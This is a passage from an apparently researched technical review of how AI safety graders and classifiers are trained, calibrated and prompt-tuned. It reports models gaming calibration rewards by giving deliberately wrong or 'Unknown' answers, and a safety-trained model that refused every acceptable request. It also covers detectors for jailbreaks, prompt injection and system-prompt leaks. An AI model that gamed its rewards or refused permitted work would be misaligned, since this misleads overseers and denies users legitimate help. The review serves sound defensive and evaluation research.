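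The theorem requires a rich enough model because both minima are taken over all possible classifiers, and a real model can represent only some of them. If the lowest cross-entropy the model can reach is 0.02 above the minimum, perfect training guarantees only that its error rate is within 20 percentage points of the lowest possible, and other parameter settings of the same model may make fewer errors.

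Minimising cross-entropy can produce many more errors than necessary in a very simple model. Suppose the raw score is one weight times one feature, and there are ten harmful items, nine with a feature value of 1 and one with a value of −10. A positive weight misses one item. Cross-entropy is lowest at a negative weight, which misses nine, because the extreme item outweighs the other nine in the total. Adding a constant to the score would remove this conflict, because the model could then get all ten right.

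Large language models are much richer than this, which favours the surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues also point out that surrogates have an advantage unrelated to computing time, because for some very rich families of models, a low value of a suitable surrogate on the training data gives a guarantee about new data, while a low error count does not.

### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

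A reasoning grader rewarded only for right verdicts gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. If it also states a confidence, nothing in the reward makes that number accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a fix called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is

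$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts.

If the model states confidence $q$ in an answer that is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. The slope with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the model does best by stating $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

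Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The last two columns are averages over six datasets the model hadn't trained on.

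| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy that claimed to be certain of every answer would have a calibration error of 0.37. The right-or-wrong reward seems to have produced a model close to this. It didn't worsen calibration on HotpotQA, because the untrained model was even more overconfident relative to its accuracy, but it raised the error on the other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46.

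The right-or-wrong reward also left some useful information in the model. On HotpotQA, the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR's stated confidence and 50%, which is chance level, for the model's own stated confidence. On the other datasets RLCR was clearly ahead, at 68% against 60%. A developer who can read token probabilities, or run a second model to estimate confidence, therefore loses less by rewarding correctness alone than the headline figures suggest.

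The RLCR reward reduced calibration error much more than asking the model to reason about its uncertainty did. Such reasoning lowered the error of the model trained on right answers from 0.37 to just 0.34, while RLCR without it reached 0.09.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Not every measure of confidence can replace the Brier term. With a logarithmic term, the counterpart of cross-entropy, a model that is 50% sure of its answer expects a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that models do learn to do this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar version of HotpotQA with different rewards.

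| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR's reward with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong plus a logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the model is less than 50% sure. With the logarithmic term, the limit is about 65%. Accuracy therefore fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, and some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

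On a set of difficult mathematics problems, RLCR's reward produced accuracy only one to two points below that of the right-or-wrong reward. Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that give no credit for wrong answers, and found that the right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfident models. One alternative, designed to lean towards underconfidence, lowered accuracy on easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gave the model no incentive to answer wrongly, which shows that a theoretically sound reward can still be hard to train on.

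These were all question-answering tasks, whereas a safety grader has only two verdicts. If it estimates a 60% chance that an output is harmful, "acceptable" still has a 40% chance of being right, so neither verdict is certain to be wrong. The trick works only if the grader can give a third answer, such as "unclear", that counts as an error. A developer can prevent this by restricting the output to the two verdicts. Even then, a reward based on the Brier term alone would not favour the more likely verdict, because "harmful" with a confidence of 0.9 would earn the same as "acceptable" with a confidence of 0.1.

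### Recall at a strict false-alarm limit

Public filters often have to keep false alarms at or below 1%, and a model that makes few errors at a threshold of 0.5 may do badly under that limit. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared safety classifiers with and without written reasoning. They found that reasoning usually improved accuracy but lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

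| Model and source of the score | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B fine-tuned for safety, token probability | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| QwQ-32B, stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The token probability is the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe" when it states its verdict. After the model had reasoned, most of these probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. At the default threshold, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items but flagged 15.3% of acceptable ones. Many of its false alarms scored as high as its correct flags, so raising the threshold enough to remove them also removed most of the correct flags.

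A developer who used error count to choose between running a model with or without reasoning would often pick the wrong mode for a strict filter. There were exceptions, such as CovidQA, a test for answers that their source doesn't support, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of those answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%, and on the other unsupported-answer tests the average generally matched or beat the better mode. However, averaging requires running the model both ways.

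*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps a safety classifier. Na used the training data from GuardReasoner, a public safety classifier that reasons before its verdict. Each of the 127,465 examples has labels and written reasoning. Na trained the same starting model twice, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to give only the verdict. The scores are F1 averaged over three tasks: judging prompts, judging responses and recognising refusals.

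| Starting model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

On the Llama model, reasoning made no difference. Na gives less weight to the T5 result because a known weakness in how such models generate text may explain the gap. The ModernBERT classifier, LeanGuard, is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs scores without generating text. It slightly outscored the released GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which scored 82.05 and 82.50, using about a hundredth of the computation.

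The reasoning seems to have followed the verdict rather than produced it. Na sampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. A simple probe of the model's internal state put its confidence in harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Chegini and colleagues saw scores rise instead, although they averaged over false alarms only.

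At a 1% false-alarm rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner, the reasoning classifier, caught 10.1%. This is only indirect evidence against training on the error count, because the two models differ in architecture, size and pretraining, and GuardReasoner wasn't trained that way. Its developers trained it first to imitate written reasoning, and then to prefer reasoning that led to the right verdict. The second step resembles a right-or-wrong reward, but nobody has measured its separate effect on recall. Chegini and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, since it switches reasoning on and off in the same type of model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training goal either.

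### Cross-entropy with wrong labels

Na also corrupted some of the training labels at random, which bears on the claim that cross-entropy is too sensitive to bad labels.

| Share of labels corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5, verdict only | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard was trained with cross-entropy and lost only 2.5 points when 30% of its training labels were corrupted. Na didn't train a reasoning classifier on the corrupted labels, so the test can't show which type of classifier is more robust.

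Random corruption is also the easiest kind of noise for a classifier with a threshold of 0.5. If 30% of labels flip at random, an item with a true probability $p$ of being harmful has a harmful label with probability $0.3 + 0.4p$. This is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is, so the ideal verdicts stay the same, but the probabilities now all lie between 0.3 and 0.7. An operator who applied the threshold of 0.09, meant for when misses are especially harmful, would flag everything. Na reports F1 for this test, which wouldn't reveal the problem. Estimating probabilities first therefore needs either fairly clean labels or a small clean set for choosing the threshold.

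Na also ran the closest thing to a direct test of the two training goals on a safety classifier, training the same encoder with generalised cross-entropy. This loss has the same formula as the tunable loss of Sypherd and colleagues and lies between cross-entropy and the expected error rate. The encoder scored 81.83, about a point below its score with ordinary cross-entropy. Moving towards the error rate didn't help here, but this run added no noise to the labels, and such a loss should be most useful when labels are noisy.

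### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on a tuning set may give more in use, because the tuning set is only a sample. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply a standard statistical method, conformal prediction, that allows for this. The developer freezes the classifier, collects $n$ new examples that are known to be acceptable, and scores them. For a new item with score $s$, the method calculates

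$$p_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1 + \text{number of the } n \text{ examples that score } s \text{ or higher}}{n + 1}$$

and flags the item if the result is at most the target false-alarm rate. This number is a rank and not a probability of harm. With 2,000 examples and a target of 1%, the method flags an item if at most 19 of the examples score as high.

If a new acceptable item comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 2,001 items, so its chance of being in the top 20 is 20/2,001, just under 1%. Ties can only lower that chance. This limit on false alarms holds for any classifier, but it doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

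Stricter targets need more examples. A 1% target needs at least 99, because with fewer the formula can't give 1% or less and the method flags nothing. A target of 0.05%, the refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its two-stage filter, needs at least 1,999. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can exceed the target. For one classifier with a 1% target, the rate averaged 0.6% regardless of the number of examples, but it varied from set to set by about 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples and about 0.2 with 1,000. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000.

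The method was tested on 39,935 emails, with the task of sorting phishing and spam from legitimate messages. The three classifiers were a small BERT model trained for the task and two older hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were prompted to state a probability. The target false-alarm rate was 1%.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Recall, conformal |
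|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three models, while the ordinary threshold, chosen on a tuning set, failed for both hosted models. The conformal guarantee depends on new items resembling the examples used to set the threshold. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false alarm rate reached 2.1%. A developer also has to repeat the procedure after every model update because the scores may change.

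Mislabelled examples can also push the threshold too high. If 20 of the 2,000 supposedly acceptable examples are really harmful and have the highest scores, they use up the whole 1% allowance for false alarms. The filter then raises almost no false alarms but catches only items that score above the lowest of the 20.

### Models that return few scores or none

GPT-4o's recall is low in these tests because it gave only ten distinct scores. A threshold has to fall between two of them, so lowering it by one step can bring many acceptable emails above it at once. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because emails that shared a score before will still share one afterwards. Loosening the target from 1% to 5% changed nothing for Claude, whose recall stayed at 87.5%.

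The main practical limit on estimating probabilities first is that many developers use a hosted model that returns only a verdict, or a stated confidence that is usually one of a few values. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, stated confidence gave a recall of zero at a 1% false-alarm rate on several datasets, although it ranked items in nearly the same order as the token probabilities.

Repeated sampling recovers some of the missing detail. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomly varying runs of GPT-4o, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and recall was 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms. This triples the cost of every check. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0% without extra runs, but 17.2% of the verdicts then depended on the random draw, so the same email could get a different verdict the next time. Training the judge with a reward like RLCR's might produce finer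 scores, but a developer needs access to the weights to do this. Calibrated judges are also useful as a source of rewards for other models.

When a model returns only verdicts, without token probabilities, a developer can trade misses against false alarms mainly by rewording the prompt. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, this raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same 1% false-alarm rate, though they still needed token probabilities to set the threshold.

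## The case for tuning the grader's written instructions

Supporters of tuning a grader's written instructions also want to minimise the error count, but they search for better wording and leave the model's weights unchanged. The search needs only the grader's verdicts on labelled items, not gradients or scores, so it works even on a hosted model that the developer can't retrain.

Supporters also value instructions because people can read them. A policy team can check the wording against its policy and edit a sentence when the policy changes. A classifier that learned the old policy from thousands of labels needs new labels and another training run.

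### Tuning by hand

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tuned grader prompts on a small human-labelled set. They wanted a reward for training language models that they could correct more quickly than human preference data. They broke a safety policy into narrow yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "it contains an apology" or "it uses judgemental language". They had observed that language models judge such statements more accurately than they apply a whole policy.

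The researchers labelled 518 replies themselves. For each statement, they ran the current prompt on those replies, looked at the mistakes and revised the wording, repeating this a few times. The final reward used the grader's probability of answering "yes", so this method also draws on the second position.

Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the grader. The largest model was right 93.6% of the time, and the three smaller ones 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%, so good wording didn't make up for a weak model. Mu and colleagues measured accuracy on the same set they had used to tune the prompts, so these figures are probably a little high.

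The team's comparison with human data shows why they wanted quick corrections. The first model they trained on human safety data refused every acceptable request in the test. Only a third of the data for acceptable requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the model hadn't learned that refusing them was wrong. The team had to repair the data and train again, whereas a better grader prompt applies to all the data immediately. In a human evaluation, the model trained with the rule-based reward avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. The model trained on the repaired human data avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases but refused 15.3% of acceptable requests.

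### How a prompt optimiser works

Prompt optimisers automate the same cycle. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced one called ProTeGi. Each round has four steps:

1. The grader judges 64 labelled items with the current instructions, and the optimiser collects the errors.
2. A language model sees the instructions with four errors at a time, and suggests four reasons why the instructions might have caused them.
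3. For each reason, the model rewrites the instructions to fix the problem, then paraphrases the rewrite twice.
4. The optimiser scores a sample of the new drafts on labelled items and keeps the best four for the next round.

The written reasons serve as a substitute for a gradient because they suggest what to change next. Scoring every draft on every item would take a lot of compute, so the optimiser uses more of its evaluations on drafts that look promising.

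One of the four test tasks was detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system break its rules. The dataset had 452 messages with human labels, and the team used 50 for tuning and 150 for testing. ProTeGi reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for a version that generated all its drafts at once. Across the four tasks, it improved on the starting instructions by an average of 15.3% and on undirected paraphrasing by 3.9%. Test scores peaked after about three rounds, and further rounds led to overfitting or no improvement.

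Pryzant and colleagues also tried scoring drafts by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. This didn't help in preliminary experiments, so they used F1, which depends only on the verdicts. This is slight evidence that counting errors works better than using probabilities, at least for choosing between prompts.

Rewriting the instructions can also change the task. One message labelled as a jailbreak asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project, and the grader missed it under the original instructions. The new draft told the grader to decide whether a message was about child grooming instead of whether it was a jailbreak. Anyone who reads that draft will see the problem, but a similar change in a model's weights would be much harder to notice.

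MIPROv2 searches over worked examples as well as instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, MIPRO. A language model drafts several sets of instructions from a summary of the data and the task. The optimiser also runs the system on training items and keeps successful runs as possible examples. It then tests combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, using a statistical model of which choices tend to score well to pick the next combination. All the instructions are drafted at the start, so the search can't use what it learns to improve them. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that examples often brought the largest gains, but that instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules, which are common in safety policies.

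*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) again rewrites the instructions from mistakes. It shows the rewriting model the full text of each run along with written feedback, which can include annotators' explanations of their labels. Always rewriting the best draft can leave the search stuck on variations of a single idea, so GEPA chooses from all the drafts that do best on at least one item, excluding any draft if another does at least as well on every item.

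Suppose draft A is right on 18 of 20 items, and draft B is right on 12, including the two that A gets wrong. GEPA keeps both, because B may contain a useful rule that A lacks. It picks A for the next rewrite 60% of the time and B 40%, in proportion to 18 and 12. On four tasks, this selection method improved on the starting prompts by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best draft.

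Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that many trained graders use. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score over six tasks was 45.2 before any tuning, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task and GEPA about 3,900 on average. GRPO scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, 38.0 to 32.0. None of the six tasks was grading, so the result supports prompt tuning as an alternative to training weights that needs fewer runs, but doesn't show that it gives graders a lower error rate.

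### Choosing a prompt under a limit on misses

These optimisers maximise an average score, and a prompt with a good average can still miss many attacks. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, set a different goal: pass as many benign items as possible while keeping the miss rate below a chosen limit. If $U(p)$ is the share of benign items that pass under prompt $p$, $R(p)$ is the miss rate and $\alpha$ is the limit, the problem is

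$$\max_p \; U(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(p) \leq \alpha$$

The limit applies to future items, whose miss rate nobody can observe. The method therefore relies on an upper confidence bound, with at most a small chance $\beta$ of being too low. If a prompt misses $k$ of $m$ attacks, the bound is the miss rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer misses would have probability $\beta$:

$$\Pr\left(\text{Binomial}(m, r) \leq k\right) = \beta$$

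A prompt is certified if its bound is no higher than $\alpha$.

The simpler of the two procedures, CPS, writes all its prompts before certifying any. The developer splits the labelled data into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for the final test. CPS draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA on each to produce 20 prompts. It then calculates each prompt's bound on the certification data and picks the certified prompt that passes the most benign items in that data.

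With 20 candidate prompts, one may look safe by luck, so CPS divides the permitted chance of failure among them. Jawad and colleagues allowed a 10% chance overall, which makes $\beta$ 0.005 for each prompt. To pass, a prompt's measured miss rate must be below the limit by a margin that grows quickly when attacks are few. On a dataset with 903 attacks for certification, a prompt can miss at most 149 (16.5%) to meet a limit of 20%. On another with 149 attacks, it can miss at most five (3.4%) to meet a limit of 10%.

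### Letting the certificates guide the search

CPS returns nothing if none of its 20 prompts qualifies. The second procedure, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to the certification results. In each round it makes up to two rewrites:

- It takes the certified prompt that passes the most benign training items, and asks a language model to revise it so that it allows some benign items it currently blocks.
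- It takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and asks for a revision that blocks some of the attacks it misses.

The language model sees only training examples. But if CRISP freely used the certification data after every rewrite, that data would become another tuning set, and the bounds would no longer hold. CRISP therefore accesses it through a procedure called Guess-and-Check, which reveals as little about the data as possible.

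Suppose the limit is 20%. If a prompt's bound on the training attacks is 25%, CRISP rejects it without using the certification data. If the training bound is 18% and the certification bound is 16%, the check succeeds and CRISP certifies the prompt at 18%. The search receives only the information that the training bound was high enough. If the training bound is 15% and the certification bound is 19%, the check fails, and the search receives a rounded version of the certification miss rate plus a margin.

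Each check uses up some of the permitted chance of failure, and a failed check uses up more. Later prompts must therefore pass stricter tests, and the search stops when it can no longer give a valid answer. CRISP uses the benign certification items only at the end, to choose among the certified prompts.

### Results on prompt injection and on output grading

The main tests used BIPIA, a collection of texts, some containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. The labels record whether a text contains these instructions, so they don't depend on annotators' judgement and probably have fewer errors than most human labels. The table gives results on the test set, with a 20% limit for CPS and CRISP.

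| Method | Missed, gpt-4o-mini | Benign passed, gpt-4o-mini | Missed, gpt-5.4-mini | Benign passed, gpt-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instructions | 60% | 90% | 38% | 93% |
| ProTeGi | 19% | 80% | 15% | 78% |
| MIPROv2 | 37% | 88% | 21% | 88% |
| GEPA | 33% | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| CPS | 12% | 86% | none certified | none certified |
| CRISP | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |

With gpt-4o-mini, the certified prompts from CPS and CRISP both missed about a third as many attacks as GEPA's prompt and passed slightly fewer benign items. On the test set of 294 attacks and 303 benign items, GEPA's prompt made about 127 errors in total, CPS's about 78 and CRISP's about 75. But the comparison favours CPS and CRISP, because the other optimisers ran once on 600 training examples, while CPS ran GEPA 20 times and both new methods used another 1,800 labelled examples to choose a prompt. Part of their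 lead may come from the extra labels and computation rather than from the limit on misses.

Jawad and colleagues tested 12 prompt-injection settings, with two graders, two datasets and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CRISP certified a prompt in every setting, but CPS failed to certify any in four of them. Two of those failures were on the smaller dataset at the 10% limit, which allowed only five misses. The other two were on BIPIA, which had plenty of certification data, so the 20 prompts were probably not safe enough.

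CRISP didn't always find the better prompt. On BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini and a 10% limit, its prompt missed 2% of attacks but passed only 58% of benign items. CPS's prompt missed 6% and passed 84%.

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. To check that this wasn't luck, the team ran CRISP on 50 new random splits of BIPIA. At a 20% limit, it certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 met the limit on test data. At a 30% limit, it certified a prompt on all 50, and all 50 met the limit. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the procedure is cautious and may block more benign items than necessary.

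The search is short. In one run at a 20% limit, a single rewrite of the starting instructions was enough for certification. The share of benign test items that passed rose from 50% after one round to 83% after ten, then did not change over another 30 rounds.

Certified prompts were not always better when the grader judged a model's outputs. One task was to detect replies that leak a confidential system prompt (a developer's instructions to a model). With a 30% limit, CPS missed 21% of leaks and passed 78% of benign replies, while ProTeGi missed 15% and passed the same share. CRISP missed 8% and passed 60%, but MIPROv2 did better on both measures, missing 6% and passing 65%. This test set had only 92 items. On the other task, detecting the disclosure of private information, MIPROv2 missed 13% and passed 97%, compared with 15% and 97% for CPS and 22% and 96% for CRISP.

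The guarantee assumes that future items resemble the certification data, so it covers neither shifted data nor people who adapt to the filter.

### When a simple rubric is hard to improve

The strongest evidence against elaborate prompt tuning comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In their April 2026 study, Dev and colleagues compared five ways of instructing a grader on four benchmarks with expert scores:

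- A single rubric gives the grader the task, the scoring scale and the answer in one prompt.
- Metaprompting asks a language model to rewrite the rubric in more detail.
- Criteria decomposition splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- The list-of-items method checks each required element of an answer in a separate call.
- Prompt optimisation uses MIPROv2, through a software framework called DSPy.

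The benchmarks covered 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers about biology (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). Five models served as graders: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a mini version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error is the average gap between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. The table gives the range across the five models.

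| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Decomposition or list of items | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 11.9–13.6% | 12.5–15.2% | 13.6–18.0% | 13.7–33.3% |
| HarmBench | 9.8–14.6% | 43.6–52.4% | 19.6–38.7% | 11.6–46.9% |
| BioTAQ | 12.0–26.3% | 12.9–25.8% | 13.6–15.5% | 12.2–28.3% |
| TwistDNA | 3.8–10.5% | 4.5–21.4% | 7.6–13.1% | 18.8–19.8% |

MIPROv2 did worse than the single rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the gaps were tiny, but on HarmBench, the benchmark closest to safety grading, MIPROv2 raised GPT-4.1's error from the single rubric's 9.8% to 46.9%. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku on BioTAQ, where the error fell from 26.3% to 25.1%. Checking items one at a time helped the smaller models on BioTAQ, perhaps because they struggle with many criteria in one prompt, but it made the two full-sized models slightly worse. Dev and colleagues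 recommend a single rubric as the default, and more complex methods only where evidence from the same domain supports them.

This study is a weak test of tuning against human labels, because MIPROv2 did not use the benchmarks' human labels. The team tuned on synthetic answers to save scarce expert grades. One model wrote each answer to match a target score, a second model had to confirm that score, and an expert then corrected any labels that looked wrong. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts overfitted to these synthetic answers, which probably differed from the real ones.

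The starting points also differed. The single rubrics for PERSUADE and HarmBench came word for word from the benchmarks' creators, and BioTAQ's came from biologists with doctorates. By contrast, CRISP started from a few lines of instructions that told the grader to block anything that "looks like an attack", and ProTeGi started from instructions that engineers wrote in one quick pass. The two sets of results are compatible, because an optimiser can improve a vague first draft much more than a rubric that experts have already refined.

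### Using workflow outcomes in place of labels

Some companies already record outcomes that can stand in for human labels. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, tuned graders at Meta that judge code changes written by AI agents. The labels were whether a change passed its tests, or whether the company merged or abandoned it. The optimiser rewrites the grader's prompt using cases where the grader's verdict differed from the outcome. It must pair every new reason to reject a change with a reason to accept one, so that the grader doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.

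With test results as labels, tuning the grader's instructions raised agreement on 85 held-out changes from 0.36 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original grader reached only 0.42 even with the best threshold, picked in hindsight on the test data. Better wording can therefore correct errors that changing the threshold can't, although this result rests on only 13 failures among the 85 changes.

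Whether a change was merged is a noisier label, since engineers may abandon good code that duplicates other work. Shahidi and colleagues therefore added a second model, the teacher, which receives the same material as the grader plus the outcome. It either explains the outcome or drops the example. When the team flipped 25% of the labels at random, this filtering cut the share of wrong labels to 20%.

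The dropped examples also help show when a grader lacks information. In one test, the grader saw only the proposed change, without the correct solution for comparison. The teacher could not explain 12 of the 13 failures, because the code looked right and only hidden tests exposed the fault. Engineers who reviewed a sample of such changes missed nearly all the failures too. A grader in that position needs more information about the change, and rewording its instructions won't help.

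## Whether human labels are accurate and numerous enough

Developers need human labels whether they minimise the error count, estimate probabilities or tune a grader's instructions. When they count errors, they treat every label as correct, but annotators make mistakes and disagree about what is harmful. There are also often too few labels to measure a low error rate.

### How often annotators agree

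How often annotators agree depends heavily on the question. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, two annotators judged whether a model had refused a harmful request and agreed on 183 of 185 responses.

Annotators can agree on most labels but still disagree about which responses are harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) had two annotators judge whether 1,050 responses complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6%, but mostly because so many responses were plainly safe. One annotator marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both annotators marked the same 93 responses, which is 54% of the 171 that at least one of them marked. A grader that copied the first annotator perfectly would make 78 errors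 against the second annotator's labels, 68 of them false alarms.

A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If one person marked 161 of the responses at random and another marked 103, they would agree on about 78% of all the responses. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is only 0.66 here. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, the average kappa was 0.31, and annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs.

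Agreement also varies with the model under test. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), a similar measure was 0.82 for GPT-4o's outputs and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Across all the models, annotators most often disagreed about whether a reply was a full refusal or a harmless answer, so a low score doesn't always mean that they disagree about harm.

### What a majority label leaves out

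Developers usually settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. Suppose 60% of people would call an output harmful. A random panel of three has a 65% chance of labelling it harmful, and two such panels would give it opposite labels 46% of the time. A classifier or grader that disagrees with the panel's label on this output is charged the same error as one that disagrees on an output everyone calls harmful.

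*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disputed posts had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive". Annotators who disagreed on these posts often highlighted the same words as their reason, so many of them probably read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hate speech.

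A classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of the unanimous test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. When the vote is two to one, a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority only 67% of the time, so the 58% is less bad than it looks. Training on the vote shares instead gave the same accuracy on disputed posts. A model with a separate output for each annotator did slightly worse on them, at 55%, but was less confident in its mistakes on the boundary between hate speech and offensive posts (0.50 on average, against 0.71 for the majority-trained model).

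### Fitting a grader to the spread of opinion

Some researchers propose training graders to predict what share of people would give each verdict. If a share $q$ of annotators call an item harmful and the grader gives it a probability $p$, the average cross-entropy over their labels is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = q$, whereas the error count is lowest for any grader that sides with the majority, whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. So this proposal suits developers who estimate probabilities. It can work with a single label per item, because the labels average out over many similar items.

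Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared two ways of using 50,000 votes on pairs of answers: ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The reward was one minus the squared difference between the model's stated probability and the vote. The table gives results for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

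| Method | Mean squared error against vote shares | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, scores rescaled | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuning, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 87.1% |

Labelling more items one time each worked better than labelling fewer items ten times each, although the training methods also differed. The votes came from a Gemini model playing different personas, not from people. On a separate test with three human annotators per item, the model trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority on 73.2% of items, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but their F1 scores were almost equal. The main comparison doesn't include the same models trained on majority votes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fitting the spread of opinion.

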